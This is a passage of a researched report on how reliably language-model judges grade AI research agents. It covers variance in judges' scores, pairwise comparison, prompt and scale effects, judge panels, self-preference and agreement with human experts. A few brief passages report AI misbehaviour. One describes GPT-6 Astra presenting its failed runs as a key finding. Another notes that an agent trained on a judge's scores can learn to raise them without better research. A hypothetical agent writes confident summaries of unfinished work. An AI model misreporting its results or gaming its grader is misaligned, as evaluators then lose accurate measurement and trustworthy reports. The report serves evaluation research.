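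The ceiling also depends on the agents, since $\sigma_a^2$ is in the numerator. Anand's 42 agents ranged from 2024 models to the newest, and a wide range makes any judge look better at telling agents apart. Among ten current frontier models, differences between agents made up only 2.8% of the score variance on MT-Bench. One judge put neighbouring agents in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

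Changing the grading instructions helped about as much as improving the group of judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own prompt, its scale from 1 to 10, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched material, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed all three at once, so we cannot separate the effect of the reference answers from that of the scale.

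The reliability of human graders is also limited. On a set of news summaries graded by both people and models, the ratio of interaction variance to agent variance was 0.34 for experts and between 0.07 and 0.13 for model judges.

### Comparing two submissions directly

A judge can read two answers and choose the better one instead of scoring each alone. Anand tested this with 12 agents, comparing each with a fixed older model on 24 prompts. Four judges made every comparison twice in each presentation order. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00. Without the oldest agents, it was still 0.95 to 0.97.

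A likely reason is that the judges no longer have to decide how many points a flaw is worth. One judge may take off a whole point for a missing caveat and another half a point, yet both may prefer the answer that includes the caveat. But some of the gain over the nine-judge figures may come from the pairwise test's smaller group of four judges. The highest ceiling for the six current judges scoring single answers was already 0.93.

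Pairwise judging also introduces error from the order in which answers are shown. An agent won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage differed between agents and reached 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel out in a ranking. Evaluators can balance it by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

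The extra work of pairwise judging is a more serious problem for research submissions, because the judge has to inspect two repositories instead of one. Many research evaluations also need information that a preference cannot provide. Agent P's replication may beat Agent Q's even though both failed to replicate the paper. Pairwise judging is suited to ranking agents, while a rubric is suited to measuring how much of the research an agent completed.

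### What carries over to research submissions

The formula applies to any evaluation in which the same judges grade every agent, so PaperBench also has a single-judge ceiling. Anand's numbers do not apply to research grading, where the interaction could plausibly be lower or higher.

A research rubric consists of many narrow questions, such as whether a training run saved its losses. These leave less room for a judge's taste than a single overall mark does, which should reduce the interaction. But they can also hide real differences between agents. In Anand's pilot study, an overall score separated agents about four times better than a checklist did, and Anand dropped the checklist.

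Research judges also differ in the evidence they examine. An agent that usually saves its findings as plots would lose points across papers under SimpleJudge, which receives no images, but not under a judge that can open the files. This agent-by-judge interaction comes from the judges' tools, so it would remain even if both judges ran on the same model.

Research evaluations have few tasks, so more of the error comes from whether the selected tasks happen to suit an agent. With the invented variances above and ten tasks, doubling either the tasks or the judges raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.62. With five tasks, doubling the tasks helps more than doubling the judges. Adding a second judge is usually still the better choice, because each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write and a new task also needs a run from every agent.

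To measure the interaction between judges and agents, at least two judges must each grade every agent's submissions. If one judge grades some agents and another grades the rest, a low score could reflect a harsh judge or a weak agent, and no later analysis can separate the two.

### New versions, prompts, formats and scales

Evaluators can change a judge without meaning to, because many commercial model names point to whichever version the provider currently serves. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders, including Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 and 4.5 with 4.6. Severity shifted in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. If a school had switched between the two versions with the largest shift in the middle of a year, its pupils' scores would have changed a lot even if their writing had stayed the same. A research leaderboard that upgrades its judge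 between two generations of agents runs the same risk.

One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study because its provider restricted access to the old version. To detect less obvious changes, Sunkavalli had every judge re-score the same 12 essays at intervals. Grading 20 essays with both versions would have revealed four of the five version shifts, but the smallest shift would have required about 100. A research evaluator could keep a set of old submissions for this purpose, but grading 100 of them would be expensive at tens of dollars per grading.

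Prompt wording has a less predictable effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges classify 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, wording alone for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between wording and judge for another 12.4%. A change in wording that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, so the average across judges hardly changes. Testing several prompts on one judge is therefore weak evidence of how they will affect another judge's ratings.

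Messing was estimating an overall safety rate, where differences in judges' severity count in full, so judge choice would account for a smaller share in a ranking of agents. Messing's calculations suggest that moderate variation in wordings and judges is enough. Three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error of the safety rate by 49% at nine times the baseline cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by another 5% at 120 times the baseline cost.

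The answer format can change a judge's verdict even when the question stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example with two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes or no on whether they were similar.

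Feldhus and colleagues traced the internal connections that produce numeric and verbal judgments in five open models. Both formats relied on a shared set of components in the middle and later layers, which compute something like a continuous quality signal. Separate components near the output then turn that signal into a number or a word. In these models, much of the inconsistency between formats arises in this last step. The models were small and the tasks short, so the mechanism may differ in the models that grade research. Still, evaluators should not assume that a faithfulness score of 0.5 in a graded rubric like Replica's corresponds to a particular verdict under PaperBench's met-or-unmet rule.

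The range of a numerical scale can also affect how a model judges the same item. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models to score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models could use fractions, so they could have given equivalent scores on all three scales. Their scores were nearly equivalent on tasks with a fairly objective answer, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On open-ended tasks, such as rating chatbot replies and summaries, each model's scores agreed substantially less across scales, especially for weaker models. Overall, the models agreed with human graders most on the scale from 0 to 5 and least on the scale from 0 to 10, but the best scale varied between benchmarks.

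Judging set-ups also differ in whether the judge scores the criteria together or separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined judges on Arena-Hard Auto, where a judge gives both an overall verdict and scores on individual criteria. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the overall verdict. Scores on most criteria also correlated with one another above 0.93, as if they all reflected a single overall impression.

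PaperBench computes the total score from the scores on individual criteria, which avoids an unexplained overall verdict. But when a judge scores all the criteria in one session, as Replica's judge does with its five dimensions, a single impression can still affect several scores. In Sunkavalli's essay study, scoring each dimension in a separate request halved this halo effect.

### Panels of judges

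When judges disagree, evaluators can average their scores. According to the formula, the average of $k$ judges has an interaction variance of $\sigma_{aj}^2/k$. Anand checked this by randomly grouping the judges into small panels and treating each panel as one judge. The measured interaction variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the prediction.

Averaging judges' scores works best when the judges come from different developers. In a test with five open models, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Three judges from one developer therefore share more preferences, and provide less independent evidence, than three from different developers.

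Averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, and a shared error doesn't show up as disagreement. If every judge gives long answers higher scores, the resulting differences between agents count as agent variance in the formula and make the benchmark look more reliable. Answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between agents on Anand's public benchmarks, so some of the apparent skill there was probably wordiness. A long, confident write-up could have a similar effect for research agents.

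Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of a rubric's criteria. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of the criteria. If all three instead get the same 15% of the criteria wrong and their remaining errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 16%, even though each judge is still wrong on 20%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that judges' errors coincide even when the judges work in very different ways. The paper compares ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All the judges applied the same criteria to 5,003 cases, including essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and medical advice.

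In the clearest result, three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged 84 cases in which one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong according to the human labels. Of their 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's exact wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 48% expected. Larger models from the three companies also mostly repeated the errors.

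Some of these shared errors may come from debatable labels. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, the panel's agreement reflects a gap in the rubric, and rewriting the criterion would help more than adding judges.

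In this study, no panel's median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best single judge under any condition. This is compatible with Anand's result because the two studies measured different things. On the news summaries, going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking of the agents rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 means an identical order.

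A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, and a split vote can show a human reviewer which criteria need attention. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than the number of judges implies. In research grading, judges with different access to the evidence may complement each other better than judges from different companies. Three models that read the same source file can all miss the same reversed sign, while a judge that reruns the program may detect that the loss goes up.

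### Judges that grade their own model

Self-preference is a form of agent-by-judge interaction in which a judge favours work from its own model. Suppose that Agent P in the first table runs on the same model as Judge C, and Agent Q on the same model as Judge D. Each judge then ranks its own model first. This does not prove favouritism, because Judge C might be the only one to notice a real strength in P's work. If only one of the judges is biased, the scores are not enough to tell which. Verdicts from humans or from a third judge in another model family would help to determine whether either judge is biased.

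In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a test of six models on its own work tasks (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch graded the tasks by hand, so this preference did not affect its scores, but it would have if the models had been the judges. The result does not show whether models prefer their own work in particular or model-written work in general. If the preference is general, using a judge from another company would not remove it.

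A judge can favour work by its own model without recognising it, because the two may make the same mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that a judge could share, from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra might accept that interpretation for the same reason that the agent did.

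More capable models do not seem to show less self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. Other measurements show a small effect. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

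Anand likewise describes self-preference as real but small, since it explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the interaction variance. That percentage understates its possible effect on a single comparison, because if a judge's own model is one of 14 in a benchmark, the favouritism affects only a fourteenth of the judge's scores. A bonus of 0.85 standard deviations of the interaction would then explain less than 5% of the variance, yet it could easily reverse the order of two similar agents.

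In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents. Favouritism cannot have produced the main result, since the judge rejected every submission, including those from its own model. But it could still have affected the rates at which agents passed single conditions. A second judge from another company would have to grade all nine agents to show whether GPT-6 Astra's own rate was too high.

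## Agreement with human graders

Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so evaluators also compare a judge's verdicts with human labels. These labels come from an expert in the research who grades the same submission against the same rubric. The measured agreement depends partly on the choice of statistic, because the usual statistics can hide errors that matter for a total score.

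### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose an expert grades a submission on 100 equally weighted criteria and finds that it meets 50, for a score of 50%. Three judges then grade the same submission.

| | Lenient judge | Balanced judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met, judge: met | 48 | 40 | 34 |
| Expert: met, judge: unmet | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Expert: unmet, judge: met | 22 | 10 | 1 |
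| Expert: unmet, judge: unmet | 28 | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Total score | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right according to the expert. For the lenient judge, this is 48 out of 70. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the truly met criteria that the judge marks as met, here 48 out of 50. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. If $TP$ is the number of criteria that both mark as met, $FP$ the number the judge wrongly marks as met, and $FN$ the number it wrongly marks as unmet, then

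$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

F1 adds false positives and false negatives together, but in a total score they offset each other. With $N$ equally weighted criteria, the judge's total minus the expert's is $(FP - FN)/N$, which is 20 points for the lenient judge and −15 for the strict one. All three judges have an F1 of 0.80, yet their totals range from 35% to 70%. Publishing precision and recall separately would reveal this difference, because a judge whose recall is higher than its precision marks more criteria as met than the expert does.

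Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share expected if both graders kept their rates of "met" verdicts but distributed them at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The balanced judge matches the expert on 80% of the criteria and would match on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. Correcting for chance matters most when a submission meets either most or few of its criteria. If a submission meets 90 of its 100 criteria, a judge that marks everything as met has an F1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0. But kappa doesn't measure the accuracy of the total score either. In the table, the strict judge has the highest kappa even though its total is 15 points too low.

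All these figures also depend on how many criteria the submission meets. The balanced judge is right about 80% of the met criteria and 80% of the unmet ones. On a weak submission that meets only 10 of 100 criteria, the same judge would pass 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Its F1 would fall to 0.44 and its kappa to 0.35, and it would report a score of 26% instead of 10%. A judge whose totals were unbiased when tested on good submissions can therefore inflate the scores of weak ones.

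### Verdicts on single criteria

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval in 2025 to test PaperBench's judge. It was an early attempt to measure how well a model judge agrees with human graders on research submissions. The test uses partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The team wrote some replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every criterion by hand and ran SimpleJudge on the same submissions with five models. The F1 scores below are averages that weight each paper equally.

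| Model behind the judge | Overall F1 | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

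Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its precision and recall were both 0.83, which is consistent with unbiased totals. But these are averages, so the judge could have been lenient on one paper and strict on another.

The differences between types of criteria are more worrying than the overall figure. The judge did best on Result Match, which accounts for only 566 of PaperBench's 8,316 criteria, perhaps because a missing result is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in code. It did worst on Code Development, where agents earn most of their points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. The judge was therefore least accurate on the criteria that separated the agents. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark,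 grades only Code Development. Starace and colleagues consider the judge's score of 0.72 on this type acceptable for tracking progress on that version.

JudgeEval contains many verdicts but only five papers, and errors within a paper are related. A judge that misreads a method can get dozens of criteria wrong. If a judge's F1 varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% interval for its average over five papers would extend about 0.10 to either side. Five papers are enough to establish that o3-mini is a much better judge than GPT-4o-mini, since the F1 gap is 0.24 and both graded the same submissions. But the test can't separate o1 from o3-mini, or provide a precise estimate of how o3-mini would do on the other 16 papers in the benchmark.

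The submissions also differ from those the judge has to grade in practice. Code adapted from the original authors' work probably meets more criteria than the work of agents that score between 3% and 21%, so the judge could inflate the agents' totals, as in the weak-submission example above. Agents may also make mistakes that look more convincing than a person's. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so 0.83 is weak evidence of how well a current judge would do.

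JudgeEval uses a single set of human labels as the ground truth, but when the judge and a label differ, either could be wrong. Starace and colleagues say that their judge is less accurate than an expert, but their chart comparing judges by cost assumes perfect human performance. Having a second expert grade the same criteria would have shown how far human graders fall short of perfect performance.

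### Judgments on whole papers

A rubric can miss what an expert cares about even when graders agree on single criteria. Lee and colleagues tested for this by asking the scientists behind their research problems to read the agents' papers. Each scientist received three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, in random order, from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They judged whether each follow-up had achieved the goal of the research direction, listed the weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and compared its quality and impact with those of the original paper.

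The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether any rubric item addressed it (coverage) and, if so, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's (matching). The percentages are averages over papers, with 95% intervals for matching.

| Subject of the criticism | Number | Covered by the rubric | Matched, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the research direction | 41 | 100% | 100% (91–100%) |
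| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% (68–91%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% (54–83%) |

Agreement falls as the questions move away from what the rubric was meant to measure. The last column leaves out criticisms that the rubric missed, so it overstates how much of the experts' opinion the evaluation captures. The rubric covered 55 of the 73 remarks on quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 35 of those 55, so the evaluation reproduced 48% of all 73. For major weaknesses, it reproduced 104 of 133, or 78%.

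The perfect result for the research direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge found that none of the papers the scientists read met all of the success conditions, so its overall answer was always negative. A judge that marked every item as unmet would also match nearly any criticism the scientists made. The check measures recall for faults but not precision, because it doesn't count faults that the judge reported and the scientist would have dismissed. To measure precision, the scientists would have to review the faults the judge reported, or read some papers that deserved to pass.

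The same scientists had proposed the conditions and edited the rubrics. Their agreement with the judge shows that the rubrics preserved what they meant, which matters because a language model wrote the first drafts. It does not show that another scientist in the field would have set the same conditions.

One disagreement was over a paper on a new way to describe atoms' surroundings in a materials model. The scientist complained that the paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge passed both rubric items on this point with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The judge had checked that the comparisons were there, which the scientist did not deny, but the scientist was assessing the argument they were supposed to support.

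Experts can also grade without a rubric. In each shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. An author of that paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission. One question was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables have changed from what a model expects. The agents' papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

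AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the same work. For the persona paper, reviews from the human author and the agent's own reviewing model both criticized the hand-picked personality traits. But the AI reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents' reviewing model mostly returned "weak reject", a milder verdict than either author's, and an external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. A weighted rubric avoids part of this problem by fixing the importance of each requirement in advance, but only for faults its writers foresaw.

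These reviews are detailed but few. Both papers were poor, so the comparison can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The human reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Each paper also had only one expert review, so the reviewer's effect on the score can't be separated from the paper's quality.

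### Ranking rival attempts

Falck and colleagues asked people to rank attempts instead of scoring them. Like pairwise judging, this avoids differences in how people use a scale but can't show whether a judge is too generous overall. The participants were current or former PhD students from leading universities, and many had papers at major machine-learning conferences. They were paid £150 per task. They saw each attempt's code, figures and transcript, but not which agent had produced it. Twenty people produced 117 rankings.

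In the larger of two studies, 19 participants produced 76 rankings, each of six attempts, across ten tasks. Falck and colleagues compared these rankings with those of their rubric judge and of a simpler judge that used the same general prompt for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance.

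| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and a human | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge agreed with people much less than it agreed with itself, and less than people agreed with one another. This experiment gives little support to Falck and colleagues' claim that the judge reliably captures human taste. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, participants sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, a preference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109).

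The team chose the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, since only those could show which judge was closer to people. This makes the judge look worse than it would on a random sample, because whenever the two judges order a pair differently, at least one of them must contradict a given human ranking. The selection doesn't force the humans to disagree with one another in the same way, so comparing 0.19 with 0.30 is not quite fair.

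The smaller study used only tasks on which the rubric judge had scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both Claude's and Codex's. Faraday is an agent that Falck and colleagues trained with the judge's scores as its reward. Such training can teach an agent to raise its scores without doing better research, so human opinion is a valuable check. Participants also put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with 33% expected by chance.

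Large differences in the judge's scores therefore help predict what experts prefer, although the experts rejected the judge's clear favourite in 29% of rankings. The result does not show that people prefer Faraday on average, because it covers only attempts that the judge had rated highly.

### How far experts agree with one another

The tau of 0.30 between two humans is not unusual for overall judgments of research. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* summarises the results, saying that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter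 at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, so the observed 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.33.

Ratings on H1 Connect, where scientists assess published papers, depend even more on the rater. In a statistical model of 239,521 ratings by 12,649 scientists, differences between raters accounted for 61% of the variance, and differences between papers and journals for only 7%. Some raters were harsher overall, and raters weighted scientific qualities differently. The papers had all passed peer review, so they probably varied less in quality than agents' submissions do, which increases the share of variance attributed to raters. The papers also averaged only 1.2 ratings each, so the data include few direct comparisons of two people judging the same work.

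These are opinions about the quality of a whole paper, and experts should agree more often on narrow criteria. Falck and colleagues' participants also ranked whole attempts. They used their own idea of a faithful replication and never saw the judge's rubric, so some of their disagreement with the judge comes from using a different standard rather than from a mistake on either side.

### What disagreement does to the measurement

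Even a perfect judge cannot fully agree with imperfect labels. Suppose an expert gives the right verdict on a share $q$ of the criteria and the judge on a share $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 90%, a perfect judge matches the labels only 90% of the time. A judge that matches them 83% of the time, as o3-mini did on JudgeEval, would be right on about 91% of the criteria. Shared errors, by contrast, make a judge look more accurate than it is. A judge that repeated all of the expert's mistakes would appear perfect but be right only 90% of the time.

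Evaluators can estimate the quality of the labels by having two experts separately grade some of the same submissions. If both are right on 90% of the criteria and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82%. A judge that agrees with one of them 82% of the time then does as well as the other expert. Taking the majority verdict of three such experts raises the accuracy of the labels from 90% to about 97%, so more of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

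Noise also limits the correlation between two sets of scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between two gradings of the same kind. Kendall's tau does not follow this formula exactly, but as a rough guide, the values of 0.66 for the judge and 0.30 for humans would limit the tau between them to about 0.44. Falck and colleagues found 0.19. Human inconsistency alone probably does not explain the gap, so the judge and the participants seem to have valued different things, at least on those ten disputed tasks.

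### Careless grading and ambiguous rubrics

The calculations above assume that each criterion has a right answer, but sometimes the rubric doesn't determine one. The clearest measurement of this comes from law exams rather than research. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

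The examiners' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders disagree more than they would by chance. The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on ten of the answers, about the same as for the models, and −0.34 on the other five, which all answered the same question.

The examiners disagreed on that question about how to score candidates who reached the right conclusion but left out the legal provision that decided the case. Under the rules, a correct answer earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good and at most 1 if it is unusable, but there is no rule for this omission. Two examiners considered it a minor gap and gave 6 to 8 points, while the third considered it fatal and gave 1 or 2. Averaging the three scores would produce a score that none of the examiners thought was right.

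On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, who formed the majority. Three scored between the lenient and strict ranges, and one came close to the strict examiner's range without consistently scoring in it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that agrees best with a human panel favours models that grade like the majority. A model that graded like the strict examiner would agree less with the panel, so it would not be chosen. The study covers only 15 answers and three examiners, but the same selection effect would arise wherever a research rubric leaves a question open.

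An evaluator can often tell an ambiguous rubric from careless grading by where the disagreements fall. Careless errors are scattered across criteria, and graders usually correct them when they return to the submission. Experts split repeatedly over an ambiguous criterion, with the same people on the same side, and each will defend their verdict when asked. For example, experts who disagree about whether eleven wins out of twelve satisfy "wins on every dataset" will probably disagree in the same way next time. Careless errors can be remedied by adding a second grader and discussing the differences. An ambiguous criterion needs to be rewritten, in this case as "wins on at least ten of the twelve datasets", because more graders will not settle what "every" means.

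When the result is a number, evaluators can settle such questions before grading starts. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) turns 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers, such as the number of stars that fit a set of conditions. For each answer, the original paper's authors set a tolerance, and a program checks whether the agent's value falls within it. This removes disagreement between graders, but the choice of tolerance still affects the score. Experts separately examined records of the agents' work for guessing and shortcuts.

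Many research criteria can't be reduced to a number, and reasonable experts will continue to read some of them differently. Where they do, publishing each expert's verdict is more informative than publishing only the majority's. Evaluators can also use human labels to correct a model judge's scores, but if the labels record only the majority's verdict, the correction will treat the minority's reading as an error.

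## How errors on single criteria add up in the total score

Human labels show how often a judge gets a single criterion wrong, but evaluations usually report total scores. When all criteria have equal weight, a false "met" verdict cancels a false "unmet" one, so the error in the total depends only on how many more there are of one kind than the other. With unequal weights, it also depends on which criteria the judge gets wrong.

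### The score as a weighted sum

Multiplying the weights along a criterion's path, as in the optimiser example, gives its share of the total. If $a_k$ is the weight of the node at step $k$ of the path and $A_k$ the summed weight of that node and its siblings, the share is

$$w_i = \prod_k \frac{a_k}{A_k},$$

and the shares of all the criteria add up to 1. If $t_i$ is the correct verdict on criterion $i$ and $v_i$ the judge's verdict, the true score is $T = \sum_i w_i t_i$ and the error in the judge's score $S$ is

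$$S - T = \sum_i w_i (v_i - t_i).$$

A false "met" adds the criterion's share, and a false "unmet" subtracts it.

### Low scores rise and gaps shrink

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ on every criterion. The met criteria carry a share $T$ of the weight, and on average the judge passes a fraction $q_1$ of it. The unmet criteria carry the remaining $1-T$, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction $1-q_0$ of that. The expected score is therefore

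$$E[S] = q_1 T + (1-q_0)(1-T) = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,T.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) derives this formula for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. In a rubric, weight replaces the number of answers.

| True score | Expected score, both rates 0.9 | Expected score, sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
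| 20% | 26% | 42% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

With both rates at 0.9, true scores of 20% and 40% become 26% and 42%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. The judge overstates every true score below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and understates every score above it. This crossover is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. Weak submissions gain because most of their weight is on unmet criteria, which the judge can only get wrong by marking them as met.

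An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the formula for $T$, but the rates depend on the submissions as well as the judge. PaperBench's judge was right on 83% of the criteria in JudgeEval. If its specificity were also 0.83 on agents' work, a worthless submission would score about 17%. But the weakest agent that Starace and colleagues tested averaged 2.6%, so at least 97% of the unmet weight in its submissions must have correctly earned no credit. Some of those rejections needed no judgment, such as when a submission had no reproduction script, and many others were probably for work that was plainly missing. Better agents may fail in less obvious ways, which would lower specificity and make scores overstate their work more.

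The errors can also run almost entirely in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists of ten items. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. At these rates the two kinds of error cancel only when about 99% of the items are present, so the expected score is too high for nearly every answer. On average, the judge inflated scores by 0.46 items out of ten.

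If error rates vary between criteria, the formula still holds as long as $q_1$ and $q_0$ are averages weighted by the criteria's weights. An unweighted error rate can mislead when the judge is more accurate on heavily weighted criteria than on lightly weighted ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges graded reports from three commercial research assistants and agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for these optional criteria and 0.53 to 0.57 for the rest. If the disagreements reflect errors, errors were slightly more common on the criteria that affect the total least.

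### When error rates differ between agents

If the judge has the same error rates for every agent, and $q_0+q_1$ is above 1, the expected scores rank the agents correctly. Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking. Suppose agents P and Q both have a true score of 30%, and the judge recognises 90% of the criteria each has met. It also rejects 90% of Q's unmet criteria, but only 80% of P's, because P writes confident summaries of work it did not finish. The expected scores are then 41% for P and 34% for Q. Even if Q's true score were 35%, its expected score would be 38%, still below P's.

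Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for this distortion. The bias in one agent's score is

$$b = (1-q_0)(1-T) - (1-q_1)\,T,$$

and the measured gap between P and Q differs from the true gap by $b_P - b_Q$. In the example, the biases are 11 and 4 points, which produces the false lead of 7. Overall accuracy would give no warning. With equal weights, the judge is right on 86.5% of the two agents' criteria taken together.

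Crayton's data compare prompts rather than agents, but the same algebra applies. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 answers per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out equal rates. A larger matched comparison, of 300 pairs of answers, gives better evidence. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt expressing certainty raised the share of answers with unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so errors by either grader could explain part of the difference.

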